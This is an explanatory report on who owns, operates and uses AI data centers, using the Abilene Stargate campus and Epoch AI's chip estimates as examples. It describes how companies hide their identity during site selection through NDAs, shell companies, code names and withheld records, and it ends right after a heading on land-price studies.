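# Ownership transparency for AI data centers and its use in compute governance

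## Who owns, runs and uses an AI data center

An AI data center is a site of one or more buildings that house chips specialized for artificial intelligence and the power and cooling equipment the chips need. Companies use these sites to train AI models and run finished models for customers. The largest known AI data center is Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, according to Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the resources going into AI. The computing equipment at Colossus 2 alone draws 1,246 megawatts.

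Ownership transparency means that the public or a government can find out who owns, runs and uses an AI data center. Often they can't, at least in the early stages, because the company choosing the site uses shell companies and nondisclosure agreements. This matters to neighbors and county officials, and to people who work on compute governance, which is the oversight of AI development through the chips and facilities it needs.

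Compute, short for computing power, can refer to the total number of operations a training run takes (FLOP) or to the speed of a chip or building in operations per second (FLOP/s). To compare sites full of different chips, Epoch AI converts everything into H100-equivalents by dividing a chip's rated speed on 8-bit operations by that of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. A Google chip that is 2.3 times as fast as an H100 counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents.

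### The layers of a facility

The question of who owns a data center usually has several correct answers, so it helps to split a facility into five layers: land, building, chips, operation and use.

The landowner owns the site and sometimes the substation on it. The building may belong to a property developer, a company that buys land and builds or leases out data centers. Often, though, the legal owner is a financing vehicle, an entity that investors set up to hold one project and borrow against it. A tenant leases all or part of the building. The chips may belong to the tenant or to another party. Operation is split between a team that keeps the power and cooling running and another that runs the software and networks that make the chips usable. A compute provider is a company that rents out access to AI chips. The user may be an AI developer (a company that trains AI models) or any other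 customer that needs the chips.

One company can hold all five layers. At many of the biggest new sites it doesn't.

### The Abilene campus

The campus at Abilene, in west Texas, is the first site of Stargate, a $500 billion building program. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* lists the main participants as the ChatGPT developer OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle, and the investment company SoftBank. Many other companies are also involved in the campus.

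Lancium, an energy and infrastructure company, owns the land and the electrical infrastructure. Crusoe, a property developer that also sells cloud computing, leases ground from Lancium and builds on it. The evidence for that lease is Baxtel's *Lancium*, an industry directory entry, which is weaker evidence than a deed but fits what local bodies have published. The Texas Economic Development Council (2024) described how Lancium brought more than 800 acres into the city limits in 2021, and Lancium's chief executive stressed the company's role as master developer in a statement from the Development Corporation of Abilene (2025). One layer up, Oracle (2025) listed only Crusoe as its development partner at Abilene in a fact sheet on its sites for OpenAI, leaving out Lancium.

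The eight Stargate buildings belong to a joint venture, initially between Crusoe and funds run by the asset manager Blue Owl Capital. Kirkland & Ellis' *Kirkland Advises Blue Owl Funds on JV and Financing* (2025), the law firm's notice of the deal, put the first phase at $3.4 billion for 206 megawatts, with a $2.3 billion construction loan arranged by JPMorgan Chase. By May 2025, Crusoe (2025) was describing a $15 billion venture for all eight buildings, with the investment firm Primary Digital Infrastructure as a further sponsor.

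Texas's building records list none of these companies as an owner. The state registers building projects to check that they are accessible to people with disabilities, and the entries are public. The Texas Department of Licensing and Regulation's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2024) for the first building lists the project as "Project Ludicrous" and the owner as Abilene DC 1, LLC, at an address in Denver. The tenant field gives a person's name and phone number but no company. The department's *Architectural Barriers Project Details Page* (2025) for Building 8 lists a different owner, Data Center 3-8 Hold Co, LLC, at the same Denver street number, and gives the tenant as "Not Assigned". Crusoe's involvement is easy to guess from the facility's name, "Crusoe Building 8". Oracle and OpenAI appear in neither entry, although the US president had announced Stargate four months before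 the second one.

The tenant is Oracle, which Kirkland & Ellis identified only as a "Fortune 100 hyperscale tenant". Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and internet companies, which Epoch AI lists as Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Oracle. CoStar, a real-estate information company, reported that Oracle had not disclosed its landlords or the locations of the data centers where it had committed to pay rent. But one landlord, Digital Realty Trust, named Oracle in its annual report as its second-largest customer.

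Oracle also owns all or most of the chips. The Decoder's *Oracle drops $40 billion on Nvidia chips for OpenAI's Texas mega-facility* relayed a Financial Times report that Oracle would spend about $40 billion on about 400,000 Nvidia chips and rent the computing power to OpenAI. That is more than twice what the joint venture raised for the buildings. The first racks arrived in June 2025, according to RCR Wireless News' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*, and in September Crusoe (2025) announced that the first phase was running on Oracle's cloud. So Oracle is the compute provider and runs the computing side. Primary Digital Infrastructure lists Crusoe among the "operators" it works with, which suggests that Crusoe looks after the buildings.

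As of November 1, 2026, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* still listed Oracle as the chip owner and OpenAI as the user. It estimated that the site had about 1.02 million H100-equivalents and 824 megawatts of computing equipment.

Chip ownership may be getting less clear-cut, however. EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* reported in November 2026 that Oracle's financing plan relies partly on hardware that customers provide. TechRepublic's *Oracle’s AI Data Center Funding Tests OCI Delivery Timelines* puts prepaid or customer-supplied hardware at $75 billion. Neither article ties any of that hardware to Abilene, but Oracle may run chips it doesn't own at some sites, and an outsider could not tell which ones.

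The company in each layer can also change. OpenAI considered expanding at Abilene but decided against it, and Microsoft took over the project (O'Brien, 2026, *Microsoft is picking up a Texas data center project OpenAI didn’t want*). Crusoe is constructing Microsoft's two buildings next to the other eight. Microsoft also holds roughly 27% of OpenAI, so tracing OpenAI's shareholders to find out who uses the Stargate buildings would lead to Microsoft, whose buildings are next door.

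In Wyoming, Crusoe chose the location, obtained the approvals and worked out the power supply, and then Google bought the whole site. The officials who approved the project ended up with a different company from the one they had dealt with, without anyone needing to use a false name.

The other Stargate sites are arranged differently from Abilene. According to Epoch AI's April 2026 survey, Vantage is building in Shackelford County, Texas, and in Wisconsin; STACK Infrastructure in New Mexico; Related Digital in Michigan; and SB Energy, a SoftBank subsidiary, in Milam County, Texas. SoftBank is due to own the hardware at two of the seven sites and Oracle at the rest. In August 2026 OpenAI became a direct tenant when it leased a 10-gigawatt campus from SB Energy (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*). OpenAI is the user in every case, but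 an outsider can learn very little about that from the name on the building.

### Ultimate parent and beneficial owner

Ownership rules tend to require disclosure of either the ultimate parent or the beneficial owner. The ultimate parent is the company at the top of a chain of ownership, and the beneficial owner is the individual who ultimately owns or controls a legal entity. People often use the terms interchangeably, and the difference hardly matters for a small private firm, where naming the person who owns the company at the top identifies both.

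The difference between an ultimate parent and a beneficial owner matters a lot for a listed company. A Microsoft subsidiary might buy farmland under a name nobody recognizes. Its ultimate parent is Microsoft, which is what the neighbors would like to know. But it may have no beneficial owner, because funds and individuals all over the world hold Microsoft's shares, and no single person comes near the 25% stake that beneficial ownership laws commonly use as a test. Meta is also listed, but Mark Zuckerberg controls most of its votes through a special class of shares, so he would count as the beneficial owner of a Meta subsidiary. When an entity belongs to a private investor, the ultimate parent may be another unfamiliar company, and only the name of the person behind it would be informative.

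A joint venture is more complicated still, because the ownership chain splits. Abilene DC 1, LLC probably belongs to the venture that financed the first building. If so, one branch leads to Crusoe and another to Blue Owl's funds. A listed company manages those funds, and outside investors supply the money.

At Abilene, neither branch leads to Oracle or OpenAI. Ownership is traced through shares, but the layers of a data center are linked by contracts: a ground lease between Lancium and Crusoe, a building lease to Oracle, and a cloud services agreement between Oracle and OpenAI. Even complete and accurate information about who owns an entity can therefore leave out both the chip owner and the user.

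### Who owns the world's AI chips

Nobody keeps a public register of AI chips, so Epoch AI uses sales to estimate how many there are and who bought them. It starts with the revenue that chip companies report to investors, especially Nvidia, whose chips make up most of the world's AI compute. It divides that revenue by estimated prices to get the number of chips, then estimates how many went to each buyer, which is harder.

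Nvidia doesn't publish how much each customer spends, but it discloses some aggregate figures. For the quarter that ended in January 2026, its finance chief said that the top five cloud providers and hyperscalers accounted for a little over 50% of data center revenue. Financial analysts have guessed at the split within that group, putting Microsoft at about 19% of Nvidia's total revenue in 2024. Data centers brought in around 88% of that total, so Microsoft's share of data center revenue would be roughly 21%.

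Epoch AI then checks these shares against what each company spends on buildings and equipment. For Meta, the analysts' figure of about 11% would have meant that Nvidia chips made up a shrinking part of its spending in 2025, during an AI boom. Epoch AI found that implausible and raised the share to about 13%. Oracle spent about half as much as Meta, but it had told investors that the "vast majority" of its spending goes on computing equipment, because it leases its buildings. Epoch AI therefore raised Oracle's share too, to 7–8%. Epoch AI assigns all of Google's and Amazon's in-house chips to Google and Amazon. Finally, it runs the whole calculation many times with random draws for the uncertain inputs and reports the median result with a range.

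By this method, Epoch AI calculated that the five hyperscalers owned 63% of the world's AI compute in the first quarter of 2024 and 71% in the last quarter of 2025. Their share of compute is much larger than their share of Nvidia's sales, in large part because of their in-house chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) reports that Google alone has about 5 million H100-equivalents, a quarter of the world total, with almost 4 million of those from chips it designed. Chinese companies together have just over 5% of the world total, not counting smuggled chips.

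That leaves a little under a quarter of the world's AI compute. Part of it belongs to companies that Epoch AI can identify, such as xAI, the AI developer that SpaceX acquired. Epoch AI puts much of the rest in a category called "Other", for which it has no comprehensive breakdown. A disclosure rule is most likely to reveal something new about chip ownership here, since the hyperscalers' totals are already known to within a tolerable margin.

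These numbers have two limits. Epoch AI informally assigns ownership to the company that seems to control the chips, even where a joint venture or outside investors legally own part of them. The estimates are also broken down only by company, not by the country or building where the chips are located.

### Who uses them

The companies that train the best-known models are mostly not the ones that own the chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) has estimates for five leading AI developers at the end of 2025:

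| AI developer | H100-equivalents in use (median) | 90% range | Main owners of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | Google, its parent |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | Meta, its parent |
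| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | SpaceX, its parent |

OpenAI and Anthropic together used about 2.9 million H100-equivalents, and cloud companies owned virtually all of them. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the two companies' combined share at 15–20% of the AI compute then operating worldwide, and the share of all five developers at probably less than half. The rest went to smaller model developers, systems that select advertisements and social media posts, and many other uses.

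The ranges in the table are wide because the evidence about chip use is weaker than the evidence about chip sales. The evidence is best for OpenAI, which has published the electrical capacity of its computing fleet, 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) uses the known power draw of Nvidia's servers to convert that figure into 1.74 million H100-equivalents. A separate calculation from OpenAI's reported cloud bill of $16.3 billion gives a similar figure, 1.64 million. The Anthropic estimate starts from a memo to OpenAI's investors, in which OpenAI estimated the capacity of Anthropic, its competitor. Google's total capacity is fairly clear, but outsiders don't know how Google divides it between DeepMind, its cloud customers and its other products.

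A data center's users can also change faster than its owners. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first large data center in Memphis, and part of Colossus 2. Colossus 1 kept the same owner, but its user was now one of that owner's direct competitors.

### Why compute is a point of oversight

Governments that want to monitor AI development can track compute more easily than algorithms or data, because chips are harder to copy. Compute is also physical, and a site like Abilene needs hundreds of megawatts of power and rows of cooling units that are visible in aerial photographs. Ownership is concentrated, with five companies holding 71% of the total. A site's capacity can be estimated roughly by multiplying the number of chips by their rated speed.

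The third property, capacity, is the least certain. In the spring of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that Abilene had 0.6 gigawatts in operation, then cut the estimate to 0.3 after a post by Oracle implied about half the original figure. Outside estimates rely on what companies choose to disclose. Capacity also doesn't show what the compute is used for. In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving users and doing research and training, and the same chips can do both. Capacity measures how fast a facility can compute, but to say anything about a training run, an overseer needs to know the total number of operations and who ordered them.

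Ownership data might help with know-your-customer (KYC) checks, in which a compute provider establishes who a customer is, who owns it and whether it poses a risk. It might also help verify who trains frontier models, which are among the most capable AI models of their time and usually take very large amounts of compute to train. At Abilene, Oracle would carry out the KYC check on OpenAI, and verification would require linking the site's eight buildings to a particular model. Both tasks concern OpenAI, but the Texas construction record names Abilene DC 1, LLC, which is connected to OpenAI through a lease with Oracle and Oracle's cloud contract with OpenAI.

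## How companies hide their identity when choosing a site

The Texas records for Abilene show how little an outsider can learn even after construction has started. Most of the concealment happens earlier, during site selection, when a company compares sites and secures land. An agent for an unnamed buyer approaches landowners and asks them to sign purchase options. A shell company or an independent front company files the papers, the project gets a code name, and local officials sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs). The local government refuses requests for its records. The company gives its name when the project wins approval or later. Few projects go through every step, and the order varies.

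Companies usually hide both their name and the fact that the project is a data center. Residents tend to learn that it is a data center before they learn the company's name.

### Approaching the landowners

In March 2025, three men offered Timothy Grosser, a family doctor, $10 million for his 250-acre farm in Mason County, Kentucky. One of them said he represented a "Fortune 100 company" that wanted the land for an industrial development, but he wouldn't name the company, the industry or himself. He then pulled out a non-disclosure agreement, or NDA (Kainz, 2025, *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans*, NBC News). If Grosser had signed, he would have learned a little about the project's purpose, timeline and size, but not who the buyer was, because the contract ruled out discussing the name until the company had announced its involvement. Grosser refused to sign or sell.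 Five months later, local officials said at a public meeting that the county was a candidate for a data center.

The offer was $40,000 an acre, and the total was 35 times what Grosser had paid for the land in 1988. Nineteen other residents also got offers, and 18 of the 20 signed contracts to sell to the unknown company if the project goes ahead. The county's industrial development authority administers these deals, so the sellers can talk to a public body but not to the buyer. The Huddleston family, which has lived on the same property for more than 150 years, signed at $60,000 an acre. When the Huddlestons heard from neighbors that the land was for a data center, they asked the authority to release them from the sale and its confidentiality clause.

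Contracts like these serve much the same purpose as purchase options, which give a buyer the right, but not the obligation, to purchase a parcel later at an agreed price. Developers use options to secure land before any public review, according to the business news site Quartz. Options also help keep the buyer's identity secret, because the deed stays in the seller's name until the sale closes. The seller can also file some of the paperwork. In Menomonie, Wisconsin, the existing landowners petitioned to have their land annexed and rezoned, according to the city's press release *Proposed Data Center* (2025), which named the prospective builder as Balloonist, LLC.

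Companies most want to hide their identity from landowners because revealing it could affect the price of the land, as the next section explains. Microsoft promised in March 2026 to stop using NDAs with local governments, but Quartz noted that the company would keep using them for private land purchases.

The secret can still get out at this stage. Neighbors with similar offers talk, as the Huddlestons' neighbors did. Electricity demand is harder to hide, because a utility has to plan for it years ahead. In Mason County, records from the regional power cooperative showed that a new customer wanted transmission upgrades for a "2.2 gigawatt data center load" by 2031, but they did not identify the customer.

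Once a sale closes, the deed is public, but it reveals the company only if readers recognize the name on it. Larry Padora, who chairs the county commissioners in Schuylkill County, Pennsylvania, had kept Amazon's name confidential under an NDA. He told Huangpu (2026), in *Data center developers are pushing Pa. government officials to sign secrecy agreements*, that everybody knew it was Amazon once the deed was on record.

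### Shell companies and front companies

Tech companies often hide their identity when choosing a site by buying it through a shell company. Quartz points out that a person can form one in Delaware or Nevada without disclosing its owners or directors. Some of these shell companies are subsidiaries that a tech company sets up for one or more projects. In other cases, an outside middleman runs a front company for a client whose name doesn't appear in its filings.

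Two projects in Arkansas seem to have used a middleman. Willowbend Capital LLC signed a memorandum of understanding with Little Rock for a 300,000-square-foot data center on 440 acres at the city's port. Forgelight Ventures LLC signed one with Conway for a data center of the same size near the airport. Each LLC represented an unnamed Fortune 100 company. The trade paper Arkansas Business noticed that the agreements were similar and cited the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette's finding that state filings listed Michael Montfort as the incorporator of both companies. He also managed both and avoided reporters.

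Land records showed that Willowbend had bought roughly 380 acres at the port for about $23 million, or around $60,000 an acre, but Google's name came from industry sources who spoke to the Democrat-Gazette. At that point Google had confirmed nothing and officials were citing their NDAs, according to White River Now, a local news site. Quartz later described both companies as fronts for Google, citing the Democrat-Gazette, and added that Willowbend had applied for permits on Google's behalf without naming it.

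Nearly all the public evidence on Willowbend and Forgelight comes from one newspaper's reporting. The evidence is stronger for Little Rock because a website about the project is now written in Google's name, though it is not on a Google domain. For Conway, the evidence is the newspaper's reporting and Montfort's name in the filings.

Google has publicly confirmed a third Arkansas site, in West Memphis, where the applicant was Groot LLC. City officials described the applicant as a US-based Fortune 100 company but cited NDAs when asked for more detail, according to WREG's *Fortune 100 company working to build data center in West Memphis*. Groot had sent plans to the US Army Corps of Engineers in December 2024 because the site needed federal approval for its effects on water. Google confirmed the site nine months later, on September 5, 2025, according to The Daily Memphian's *Google confirms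 West Memphis data center*. In October, Google (2025) announced a $4 billion investment in Arkansas that included the site.

Shell companies have to give details on official forms, and those details often reveal who is behind them. Hunterbrook Media's *Meta Secretly Behind $1B Ohio Data Center Facing Community Pushback* uses such a form to link Meta to J5 LLC, a company with which officials in Piqua, Ohio, had signed an NDA. An annual filing by J5's Nevada branch gave its address as 1601 Willow Road in Menlo Park, California, a building at Meta's headquarters. The manager named on the form, David Kling, had been one of Meta's senior lawyers. Hunterbrook is a news outlet with an investment affiliate, which reported no positions related to the article.

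Hunterbrook then looked up Pamela Gregorski, who had signed J5's registrations and works for a Delaware firm that provides incorporation services. A database of legal entities listed her as an officer of 78 companies. Six of them had links to data centers, and four of those six were already known to be Meta's. Her signature alone is weak evidence, since the other 72 companies had no such link. The headquarters address is much better evidence. Hunterbrook also found that DB Stu LLC, which had proposed a data center in Mount Orab, Ohio, was formed on the same day as Balloonist LLC, the confirmed Meta subsidiary named in Menomonie's press release. J5 and DB Stu used almost identical NDAs. Meta didn't respond to Hunterbrook's questions about J5.

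### Code names

When a company hides its identity, officials need another name for its project in agendas, minutes and emails. In Rosemount, Minnesota, they used "Project Bigfoot" for more than a year. Meta was behind Jimnist LLC, the company named on the paperwork. According to the Minnesota Star Tribune's *NDAs, code names and shell companies* (2025), a Meta representative emailed the University of Minnesota under the name "Ken Confidential". Rosemount rezoned the land and approved a development plan without publicly saying that the project was a data center. Meta disclosed its involvement in 2023.

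A code name can hide a project in records that remain public, because a resident who searches the minutes for "data center" finds nothing. Leaders in Hermantown, Minnesota, were discussing "Project Loon" in private by September 2024. Over the following year, the city changed its land use plans and started an environmental review of the site, while turning away neighbors who asked whether the project was a data center. The Star Tribune learned from public records that it was. In December 2025, Hermantown still wouldn't name the company or say whether the city knew the name. It was dealing with Mortenson, a construction firm acting for what the city called a Fortune 50 business.

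### What officials sign

The company often wants the NDA signed before it will hold a first meeting. Talen Energy asked the supervisors of Anthony Township, Pennsylvania, to sign one after they had set a date to meet. Supervisor Craig High refused, and the meeting never happened. He learned months later that Talen had wanted to talk about a data center. North Mankato, Minnesota, agreed to sign an NDA five minutes after the property developer's email arrived.

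Officials who sign get some information, but not always much. Padora, who signed in Pennsylvania, said the only confidential thing he learned at the meeting was that the planned "end user" was Amazon. In zoning disputes, this term means the company that will occupy the data center, not the AI developer or other customer that will run programs on the chips. Amazon rents computing power to many customers.

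Sometimes the developer may not have an end user yet. A lawyer for a proposed 1.4 million-square-foot data center in Limerick Township, Pennsylvania, told supervisors he wasn't at liberty to disclose the potential end users, but said that several companies were interested and that one would become a partner after the project got zoning approval. If that's accurate, an official who demanded the end user's name at the zoning stage would get a list of candidates at best.

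NDAs can also prevent officials from telling their own colleagues about a project. Type Investigations, a nonprofit newsroom, and its partner, the Gulf States Newsroom, found that at least 50 public officials in Louisiana had signed NDAs with the state's economic development agency since early 2024. Michigan Public later reported a count of at least 54 in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs*. Danny McCormick, the state representative for the rural area where Amazon is building, said he knew nothing about the project before the governor announced it. Colleagues in neighboring districts had signed NDAs and couldn't tell him. Large companies also require their own NDAs. Meta required one from everyone involved in the negotiations over Hyperion, its Louisiana data center.

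Non-disclosure agreements typically define confidential information very broadly. Uphaus, in *Local Jurisdictions Have Signed Non-Disclosure Agreements with Data Center Companies*, quoted one that Amazon used with two local governments in Virginia. It covered all nonpublic information about Amazon that the company marked as confidential or that "reasonably should be considered as confidential", so officials have to guess what a judge would think reasonable. Uphaus reported that such agreements often cover the development's size and its water and energy demand, and sometimes the company's name.

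The Frontier, an investigative newsroom in Oklahoma, published the terms of five NDAs:

| City and company | Signed | Data center announced | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claremore, Beale Infrastructure | February 2024 | January 2026 | Two years |
| Coweta, Beale Infrastructure (city manager) | May 2024 | October 2025 | No expiry date |
| Coweta, Beale Infrastructure (mayor and vice-mayor) | September 2025 | October 2025 | Until a final agreement, or two years after the last disclosure; officials must keep the information confidential for five years |
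| Yukon, Beltline | May 2025 | August 2025 | Two years |
| Sand Springs, Google | October 2025 | November 2025 | Five years |

The time between signing and announcement ranges from about a month to almost two years. All but the Claremore agreement can bind officials long after the announcement, so they protect more than the company's name. The Claremore and Coweta agreements treat their own existence as confidential, so an official who fully complies can't explain why he isn't answering a question. Most of the five agreements let the company ask a court to stop a disclosure, and some also provide for damages. The Frontier lists no penalty for the Yukon agreement.

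Most governments are also subject to public records laws, and the NDAs have to account for them. Kainz found that many NDAs require officials to limit disclosure as far as the law allows and to warn the company about a records request first, so that it has a "reasonable opportunity to prevent disclosure". The West Memphis agreement went further and obliged the city to assert every available exemption. In a milder agreement with an Arizona city, which the news outlet AZ Luminaria published as *Mutual Non Disclosure Agreement* (2025), the company acknowledges that the city must release public records promptly unless a specific exemption applies.

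The City of New Albany, Ohio, which has many data centers, has a *Sample Economic Development NDA* (2026) that requires a company wanting to keep a record secret to either reach an agreement with the person who requested it or go to court itself. The company must also defend the city against any resulting claim and pay the city's legal fees.

None of these clauses can change what the law requires. The UNC School of Government's *Non-Disclosure Agreements and Economic Development* (2026), a guide for local officials in North Carolina, states that a contract can't override a public records statute, and the state now expressly bars NDAs that try to. Padora's county solicitor told the company much the same and called the signature pointless. But an NDA still stops officials from volunteering information and gives the company time to object before a record is released. High worried that an official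 who signs could be sued by the company for talking or by the public for not talking.

### Asking for the records

Local governments that refuse a records request usually rely on an exemption in the records law. Jennifer Setty-Botkin, who lives across the road from one of the Mason County landowners who agreed to sell, asked the county for contracts, impact studies and minutes. The county rejected her request and another from NBC News, and appeals failed. Kentucky exempts records about the prospective location of a business until a public disclosure has documented the company's interest in the place, so in effect the company decides when the exemption ends. North Carolina's exemption is also temporary. It allows a local government to withhold records about a business location for as long as releasing them would frustrate the purpose they were made for.

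Port Washington, Wisconsin, got a similar result without an NDA. The city is the site of a $15 billion data center for OpenAI and Oracle, and its mayor had boasted of refusing to sign anything. Kertscher (2026), in *Wisconsin communities face scrutiny over data center secrecy beyond use of NDAs*, reported that a resident asked for the city's communications with the property developer, heard nothing for nearly three months, and sued. The city then sent her the emails without their attachments, one of which was a draft of the development agreement, and argued that she hadn't specifically asked for attachments. A judge rejected that argument, and the city turned over the attachments in February 2026, about six months after the request.

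Requests for documents work often enough that companies have reason to worry about them. The Brown County Press asked for and obtained a land contract marked "confidential", which it reported on in *Purchase and Sale Agreement on Mt. Orab mega site lists data center*. The contract listed a data center as the site's intended use. In a statement, the village council defended its NDAs as standard practice (Village of Mount Orab, 2026).

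In September 2026 the Arkansas Democrat-Gazette published confidential details of power agreements for Google's West Memphis site, which it had obtained through a records request. The utility, Entergy Arkansas, called the release a mistake and asked a federal judge to stop two news outlets from disclosing the terms. The judge refused, News From The States reported. Entergy's agreements were with another Google subsidiary, Altitude Capital LLC, so anyone searching for Groot would have missed them.

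Even a successful records request may not reveal the company's name. When student researchers in Virginia obtained Caroline County's NDAs, officials had blacked out the company's name in one of them. Culpeper County had signed an NDA with an entity identified only as "The Company".

### Beaver Dam, from NDA to announcement

Beaver Dam, a Wisconsin city of about 16,000 people, went through almost the whole sequence, and the dates are unusually well documented. The dates up to February 2025 come from Wisconsin Watch (2026), a nonprofit newsroom.

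- December 1, 2023: The Beaver Dam Area Development Corporation, a quasi-public nonprofit that works for the city, signs an NDA with Balloonist LLC. The text refers only to a "project" and forbids the corporation to reveal that the project exists.
- July 2024: The city council votes 12–0 for a predevelopment agreement with a second shell company, Degas LLC. The agenda and minutes don't mention a data center.
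- November 2024: The council creates a special tax district to help fund the development. The agenda and minutes again leave out the data center, although the agreement itself mentions it.
- February 2025: The development corporation announces a "potential data center project" without naming the company.
- April 4, 2025: Bloomberg News reports that the company is Meta and that it reached a deal with the state in February under an alias. Meta declines to comment.
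- November 12, 2025: Meta announces the project at a ceremonial groundbreaking.

Residents therefore waited 14 months to hear that a data center was coming, 16 months for a news report naming Meta, and more than 23 months for Meta to confirm its involvement. Wisconsin Watch dates the confirmation to December 2025, but WEDC's *Meta, state and local officials announce $1 billion data center investment* (2025), a release from the state's economic development agency, is dated November. When it announced the project, Meta (2025) described the site as its 30th data center and as designed for AI.

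The state agency knew the company's identity well before then. Reuters asked it about the Bloomberg story in April, and it gave no comment, according to *Meta plans nearly $1 billion data center project in Wisconsin* (Babu, 2025). Data Center Dynamics' *Meta plans $837m data center project in Wisconsin* quotes the agency as saying that its practice is to identify companies once a contract is approved. The public therefore learns the name too late to affect the contract. Residents picketed outside the groundbreaking, and one asked how the city could approve such a project in secrecy, according to Daily Dodge's *Meta Steps Forward as Beaver Dam AI Data Center Owner*.

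Trent Campbell, who leads the development corporation, thinks the city was as transparent as it could be. He told Wisconsin Watch that for months after the NDA nobody knew whether the data center would happen, and that the state had marked the site for a major development in 2019. That is a reasonable defense of the first few months, but it is harder to apply to November 2024, when the council was already arranging the finances.

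The site's expected power use stayed secret after Meta's announcement. An environmental law group sued the state's utility regulator on December 9 for refusing to release records of how much electricity the site would use, according to ENR's *Lawsuit Filed Over Power Use Records at $1B Wisconsin Data Center*. In February 2026 an administrative law judge told the local utility to refile a related application with fewer redactions. Anyone estimating the site's computing capacity would want both its power use and its owner's name, and the two came out separately.

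Balloonist also signed an NDA with Menomonie, 200 miles away, in February 2024. Two months later, the city council defined "warehousing" in a land use ordinance to include data centers. The city announced the data center proposal in July 2025, naming only Balloonist. By then Bloomberg had linked Meta to a Wisconsin project, and a shell company is easier to trace when it appears in two cities. Menomonie's mayor put the project on hold that September.

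### How common the practice is

Nobody has drawn a random national sample of data center projects and checked how many concealed the company behind them. The widest survey, which Kainz reported for NBC News in October 2025, covered more than 30 proposals in 14 states. In a majority of them, local officials had signed NDAs and worked with what appeared to be shell companies. The article gives neither the exact share nor the method NBC News used to pick the proposals. Reporters are more likely to hear about contested projects than uncontested ones, so the survey could easily overrepresent secretive projects.

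The best-designed count of NDAs comes from Virginia, where Eric Bonds, a sociologist, and Viktor Newby, a student, sent records requests to every locality with a proposed or existing data center project. Of 31 localities, 25 had at least one NDA with a data center company, according to the University of Mary Washington's *Bonds and UMW Student Share Research and Perspective for Virginia Mercury*. Because the researchers started from a full list and not from known controversies, the result is hard to dismiss as cherry-picked. Wisconsin Watch and Michigan Public both reported it as 25 of 31 projects, but the figure counts localities, so a county with ten data centers and a single NDA counts once.

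The Virginia figure could be too low or too high. Bonds thinks it is too low, because officials might define an agreement in a way that exempts it from public records disclosure. But some of the agreements may have had little to do with any data center that was built. The only one from the city of Fredericksburg was a 2018 contract with Amazon for a project that apparently never happened, and the researchers noted that Amazon might have signed some of its NDAs for distribution centers.

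Two smaller state counts by journalists show the same pattern. Wisconsin Watch looked at seven major projects and found NDAs in four municipalities: Beaver Dam, Menomonie, Kenosha and Janesville. Kertscher later added a fifth, the town of Beloit, which had signed with Cambrin LLC over "Project Corn Maze" more than a year before saying anything in public. The Minnesota Star Tribune asked all 12 cities with a known data center proposal, and only four had never signed an NDA. Its list would have missed any city that was still keeping its project secret in December 2025. Huangpu's tally of at least eight NDAs in Pennsylvania and Louisiana's count of 54 have no denominators, so neither can be turned into a rate. Louisiana's count also includes agreements about a steel mill and a golf tournament.

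Together, the counts suggest that NDAs are normal for large data center projects, and a majority practice in the places where someone has checked. The counts are weaker evidence of how often companies hide their names. Port Washington withheld documents without ever signing an NDA. Becker, Minnesota, signed one with Microsoft, but Microsoft revealed its interest early by buying the land under its own name.

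## Why companies hide their identity: land prices, rivals and competing localities

Microsoft's purchase in Becker shows that a company can get a data center site without hiding its identity. Many companies hide it anyway, partly because landowners ask for more once they know that a rich company needs their parcel, and partly because rivals may bid for the same land and electricity. Secrecy also helps companies when towns, counties and states bid against each other with tax breaks. It costs landowners money, and it can cost taxpayers money when localities don't know which company they are dealing with. Rivals lose a chance at the site, which also hurts landowners because they lose a possible second bidder.

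### Landowners and the holdout problem

A company usually has to put together a large site by buying parcels from several owners, which economists call land assembly. This creates the holdout problem, in which the last owners to sell can demand far more than their land is otherwise worth because the site may be useless without it.

Suppose a company wants ten adjoining farms. Each is worth $1 million to its owner, and the combined site is worth $30 million to the company. After nine owners sell for $1.2 million each, the company has spent $10.8 million on land that would fetch about $9 million as farms. Adding the tenth farm would make the land worth $30 million, so the company would pay up to $21 million for it. If the last owner knows that and they split the difference, she gets $11 million for a $1 million farm, and the project still makes money. But if two owners hold out for $11 million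 each, the ten farms cost $31.6 million, more than the site is worth, so a company that expects this won't start buying.

The owner can ask for $11 million only if she knows that somebody is assembling a site, that the site needs her farm, and roughly what the site is worth. She can infer much of this if the buyer is a famous company like Google, which is clearly not buying the land to farm it. Using several shell companies that look unrelated also hides the fact that one buyer is acquiring all the parcels.

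Purchase options partly substitute for secrecy, and the more alternative sites a company has, the less secrecy it needs. A company that has paid small fees for options on nine farms, instead of buying them, can still abandon the site. If an equally good site nearby would cost $15 million, the tenth owner can't get more than $4.2 million, because above that price the company would choose the other site.

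Walt Disney World is the usual historical example. By 1964 Disney had found a cheap stretch of Florida swampland with many owners, and it bought through shell companies to make the purchases look like a coincidence, according to the American Economic Association's *Is it too hard for cities to get denser?* (2016). Quartz reports that Disney bought 27,443 acres from 51 owners at an average of $182 an acre. When the Orlando Sentinel broke the story in October 1965, land prices in the area jumped, by more than 1,000% according to Quartz. Disney kept buying at the higher prices because it still wanted the remaining parcels.

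Disney's identity may explain only part of that jump. People who learned that Disney was the buyer could also guess that it was planning something big, and land near a major attraction is worth more to anyone who wants to build a hotel, whoever owns the attraction.

### What the land studies measured

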